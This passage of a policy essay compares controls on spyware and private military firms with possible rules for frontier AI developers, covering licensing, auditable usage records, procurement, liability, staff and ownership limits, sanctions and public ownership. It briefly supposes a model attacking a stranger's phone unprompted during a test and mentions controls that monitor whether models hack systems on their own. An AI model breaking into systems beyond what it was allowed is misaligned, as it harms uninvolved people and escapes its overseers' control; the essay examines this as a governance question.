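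The rules for military contractors would not apply until a state hired the company to help use the exploit. The client state would then have to make sure the engineers knew the laws of war and punish violations, duties that the Montreux Document restates. Many states would also have to review the exploit as a new weapon under Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined. If the attack injured someone, the company could defend itself in an American court by showing that the government had directed the specific act at issue. These rules do not cover other people with the same kind of phone, who would remain exposed for as long as the client kept the flaw secret.

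Current American AI rules mostly cover models rather than what models find. The developer could volunteer the model for government testing under the order of June 2026, and the Commerce Department could restrict it by letter. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA already has a key role in the voluntary testing programme. The agency reportedly also wants to be the first to see important findings in cryptography, and officials could easily extend this to phones. The NSA would then have to choose between getting the flaw repaired and using it. In the EU, the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand information about the most powerful general-purpose models, examine them and restrict their availability. None of these American or EU measures requires anyone to warn the phone's maker.

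The developer would probably warn the maker anyway, because another company's model could find the same flaw within months. But Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptographic discoveries first, and even a few weeks' delay in warning the maker would give an agency time to exploit the flaw.

Suppose the model tries the exploit on a stranger's phone during the test. No client chose the target and no employee meant to break in, so it would be hard to prosecute anyone under a hacking law that punishes intentional access. The export rules would not help, because nobody sold anything. The stranger's best option might be an ordinary negligence suit against the developer. The nearest precedent is Winston Hencely's case against Fluor, which concerned how carefully the company had supervised a worker who did something it never asked him to do.

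## Which controls could be carried over to AI developers

Seven controls that could apply to AI developers have some counterpart in the spyware and private military industries, although states used several of them badly or only once. The American rules and proposals of late 2026 mostly cover licensing and inspection, and barely address the other five.

### Licences with criteria, reasons and an appeal

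The June shutdown of Fable 5 showed the problem with licensing by private letter. According to FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. A better system would start with a statute that lists which capabilities need a licence, such as breaking into computers without human help, and sets out how the government tests for them. The licensing agency would have to decide by a deadline and give written reasons. A developer could then appeal to a court with access to the classified evidence, an option that Israel's law largely denies NSO.

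Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to this. His essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even a training run inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says this would be close to a licence to train. The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress override a restriction.

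David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Spyware provides a precedent. NSO's chairman volunteered for Israeli licensing before the ministry required it, and NSO has pointed to its licences ever since. Anthropic would also have less to change under the plan than some rivals, since it already works with outside evaluators and waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better ones. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers), both of which would hurt Anthropic's competitors.

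Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Parekh notes that Amodei does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, and wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. Sacks's worry is a good reason to keep developers from writing the tests. It has support on the left from Noah (2026), who favours regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the worry is a poor reason to keep the current system, in which favouritism would be much harder to detect.

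### Records that an outsider can inspect

Each Pegasus buyer kept its own log of targets, and Panama lost its log along with its Pegasus machine. An AI developer could keep records of how clients use its model, and a court or parliamentary committee could inspect the records after a complaint.

Intelligence agencies would rightly object that handing over such records in full would expose their targets and sources, and that a company holding them would attract foreign spy services. The client could instead store the records itself and send the developer only a fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the record that changes if anyone edits it. The code does not reveal the record's contents. An inspector with a security clearance could later check the client's files against the codes. In Panama, this would have shown how many entries were missing, though it would not have recovered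 the target list.

Someone still has to judge whether each target was lawful, and that inspector needs protection from the people being inspected. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of the US government's inspectors general in January 2025, so a court would be a safer choice than an inspector general. Foreign clients would be harder to inspect, because an ally is unlikely to let American inspectors read its list of targets, and some governments refused even an online connection to NSO. A developer could decline those sales, but the client might then use an open model, with no records for anyone to inspect.

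Existing schemes inspect the developer rather than the client. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks systems unprompted;
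- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members that oversees all of this.

Under deadlines the White House announced on 3 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord creates no legal duties,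 though Trump called it morally binding.

Amodei's plan would make inspection compulsory. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access", much as bank supervisors do. State laws require less. According to the trade site The Paypers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

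These measures could reveal that a model had broken into a stranger's computer during a test, but probably not that a police force had used a model to spy on a journalist, the abuse that made Pegasus notorious.

### Purchasing rules

A government can also write its demands into contracts, as the State Department did when it required the companies guarding its diplomats to join the industry's association. Congress could forbid agencies to buy AI tools for hacking or surveillance unless the developer passes an outside audit and the agency names the official who approves targets. The accord's promises could become contract terms too, so that a company would lose business for missing a deadline, which now carries no penalty.

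A buyer's leverage restrains developers only if the buyer wants restraint. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order used the same leverage to loosen restraints. A statute would be harder to reverse than an order from the executive branch, but Congress would have to pass it over the purchasing agencies' objections.

Purchasing rules would also affect some companies much more than others. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's business, but Twenty has no known customers outside the US military, so it could hardly ignore conditions in its contracts. Companies like Twenty are also where such conditions are most needed.

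### A right to sue

Sacks and Amodei agree that developers should face lawsuits. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), but he still wants product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to keep the companies in check (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

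Since *Cisco*, existing American law has offered foreign victims little. A new statute could let people of any nationality sue a developer that knowingly supplied a model for unlawful spying or violence, or that carelessly let an agent break into their device. The time limit for suing would run from the day the victim discovered the harm. A developer could defend itself by showing that the government had validly ordered the specific act and that the developer had disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defense would roughly follow *Boyle* and *Hencely*, and it would not apply when a model did something nobody had ordered.

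EU strict liability rules that cover software start to apply on 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove carelessness, but the rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a person whose messages a government merely read would gain little. The California and New York laws rely on fines, which do not compensate victims.

A right to sue doesn't help people who never learn they were hacked. Those who do find out may still lose, because an American judge can dismiss a case that cannot proceed without exposing state secrets. Letting technology platforms sue would help, because WhatsApp could detect an attack that its users could not. But lawsuits will mostly reach cases that have already become scandals unless someone keeps records of how the tools are used.

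### Limits on staff and owners

After the DarkMatter affair, Congress barred former intelligence staff from certain foreign jobs for 30 months. A similar rule could cover the few people at an AI company who work on classified operations or know of unpublished software flaws that its models have found. They could move to another American developer, but not to a foreign government or a company it controls. The government could identify them from the security clearances that the NSA is reportedly considering for cryptography work.

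Most AI researchers have never worked for a government, many are foreign citizens, and California, where the largest developers are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A broad ban on where former employees can work would drive away the staff who make these companies useful. It could also deter employees from reporting abuses, a right California law protects. A narrow ban is easier to defend, and it could be shorter than the one for spies because a flaw or a lead over rival models often lasts only months. It would not prevent theft by current employees such as Peter Williams, who was still running Trenchant when he sold its exploits.

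A new owner can redirect a whole company. White House opposition helped stop L3Harris from buying NSO's technology, but other American investors later acquired NSO. A federal committee already reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Congress could extend such reviews to domestic buyers of any developer that sells offensive tools, and to deals that transfer a model's weights without selling the company. The reviewers could approve a sale on the condition that the buyer keeps existing limits on customers.

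The power to approve who may own an AI developer would be easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which his family has invested. Control over ownership would be even more tempting to misuse. Approval of owners would therefore need published criteria and an appeal process, for the same reasons that a licence does. For a publicly traded company, the approval requirement could cover only large stakes.

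### Penalties that reach the state

The first US sanctions over the Colombian fighters in Sudan covered only the recruiters, but a law could require more. The Leahy Law, for example, bars the United States from giving military aid to a foreign security force unit that has committed gross violations of human rights. A similar law for AI would deny American models to any foreign agency found to have used one to hack dissidents or plan attacks on civilians. A second finding would extend the ban to the agency's whole government and to advanced chips.

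This would hurt more than freezing a recruiter's bank account, since few countries can make either product. Amodei also wants to use chip exports as leverage, but to keep China from catching up rather than to punish abuse.

Automatic penalties still depend on an official making the finding that triggers them, so a government could protect an ally by never making it. Congress could assign the finding to an independent body, but presidents usually insist on the power to waive sanctions, and they would have strong reasons to use it for a partner such as the UAE.

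If the American government misuses a model, no foreign state is likely to punish it. American prosecutors would have to take individual officials to court, as Polish prosecutors are trying to do, but a president can pardon anyone convicted of a federal crime. Of the seven controls, this one has the least chance of adoption, although it addresses the most persistent failure in the older industries.

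### What the proposals cover

| Control | Amodei's plan | White House accord | California, New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with reasons and appeal | Mostly; the government could block training or release under a set process | No | No |
| Inspectable records of use | Partly; evaluators inside the developer | Partly; an auditor the developer hires | Partly; incident reports, and audits in Illinois |
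| Purchasing rules | No | No | No |
| Right to sue | Partly; keeps existing liability | No | No; fines instead |
| Limits on staff | No | No | No |
| Approval of new owners | No | No | No |
| Penalties on the client state | No | No | No |

None of them covers purchasing, staff, ownership or client states, partly because they mainly address accidents and misuse by outsiders such as criminals and terrorists. In the spyware cases, governments misused products they had bought lawfully.

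Congress may not add many controls soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and promise comprehensive legislation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside his company. A federal law could even weaken existing controls. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that, depending on its final scope, might suspend the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

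### Public ownership

Instead of controlling a private supplier, a government could own it. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of what it could do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the company thus conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. If so, it is hard to justify letting a chief executive who answers to shareholders decide who gets them. A public laboratory would answer to elected politicians and have no investors urging it to find new customers. It would also end disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because no outside supplier could set conditions.

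The Cairo Review expects the United States to tighten control over AI developers gradually rather than seize one soon. The government would start with compulsory reporting, then control who may use a model, and then move developers into classified work under its direction. Full nationalisation would follow only if those steps failed or there were a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a leap in capability that officials learned about too late. A takeover would also raise constitutional questions and require enormous compensation. Trump has shown interest in the cheaper option of taking government shares in the leading companies, as the government has done with the chipmaker Intel. But owning shares would give the government a financial interest in the sales of companies it is supposed to restrain.

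The main objection to nationalising AI developers is Johansen and Kruck's trade-off between competence and control, in which tighter state control can reduce competence. The Cairo Review makes the same point about China, where a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with all the computing power it wanted. Russia may have faced the same trade-off. Africa Corps obeys the defence ministry, which Wagner did not, but it has struggled in Mali. Its enemies there have also grown stronger, so state control may not be the cause.

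The American nuclear-weapons laboratories suggest the loss need not be severe. The government owns them, private contractors run them, and they have attracted first-rate scientists for 80 years. But AI researchers, unlike weapons designers, who have few other employers, can choose among several companies that pay far more than a government would. A state could reduce this problem by leaving general models in private hands and developing only the specialised hacking versions itself. It would still depend on a company for the underlying model, but it would not need that company's engineers inside its intelligence agencies.

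Public ownership also does little about abuse by the client, because the government would be both owner and client. Poland's anti-corruption bureau, a public body, used Pegasus against the opposition. A state laboratory could not refuse an order as Anthropic did, and nobody could blacklist it or cancel its contract. Inspectable records and a right to sue would therefore matter more under public ownership than they do now, and the government would have more reason to resist both.
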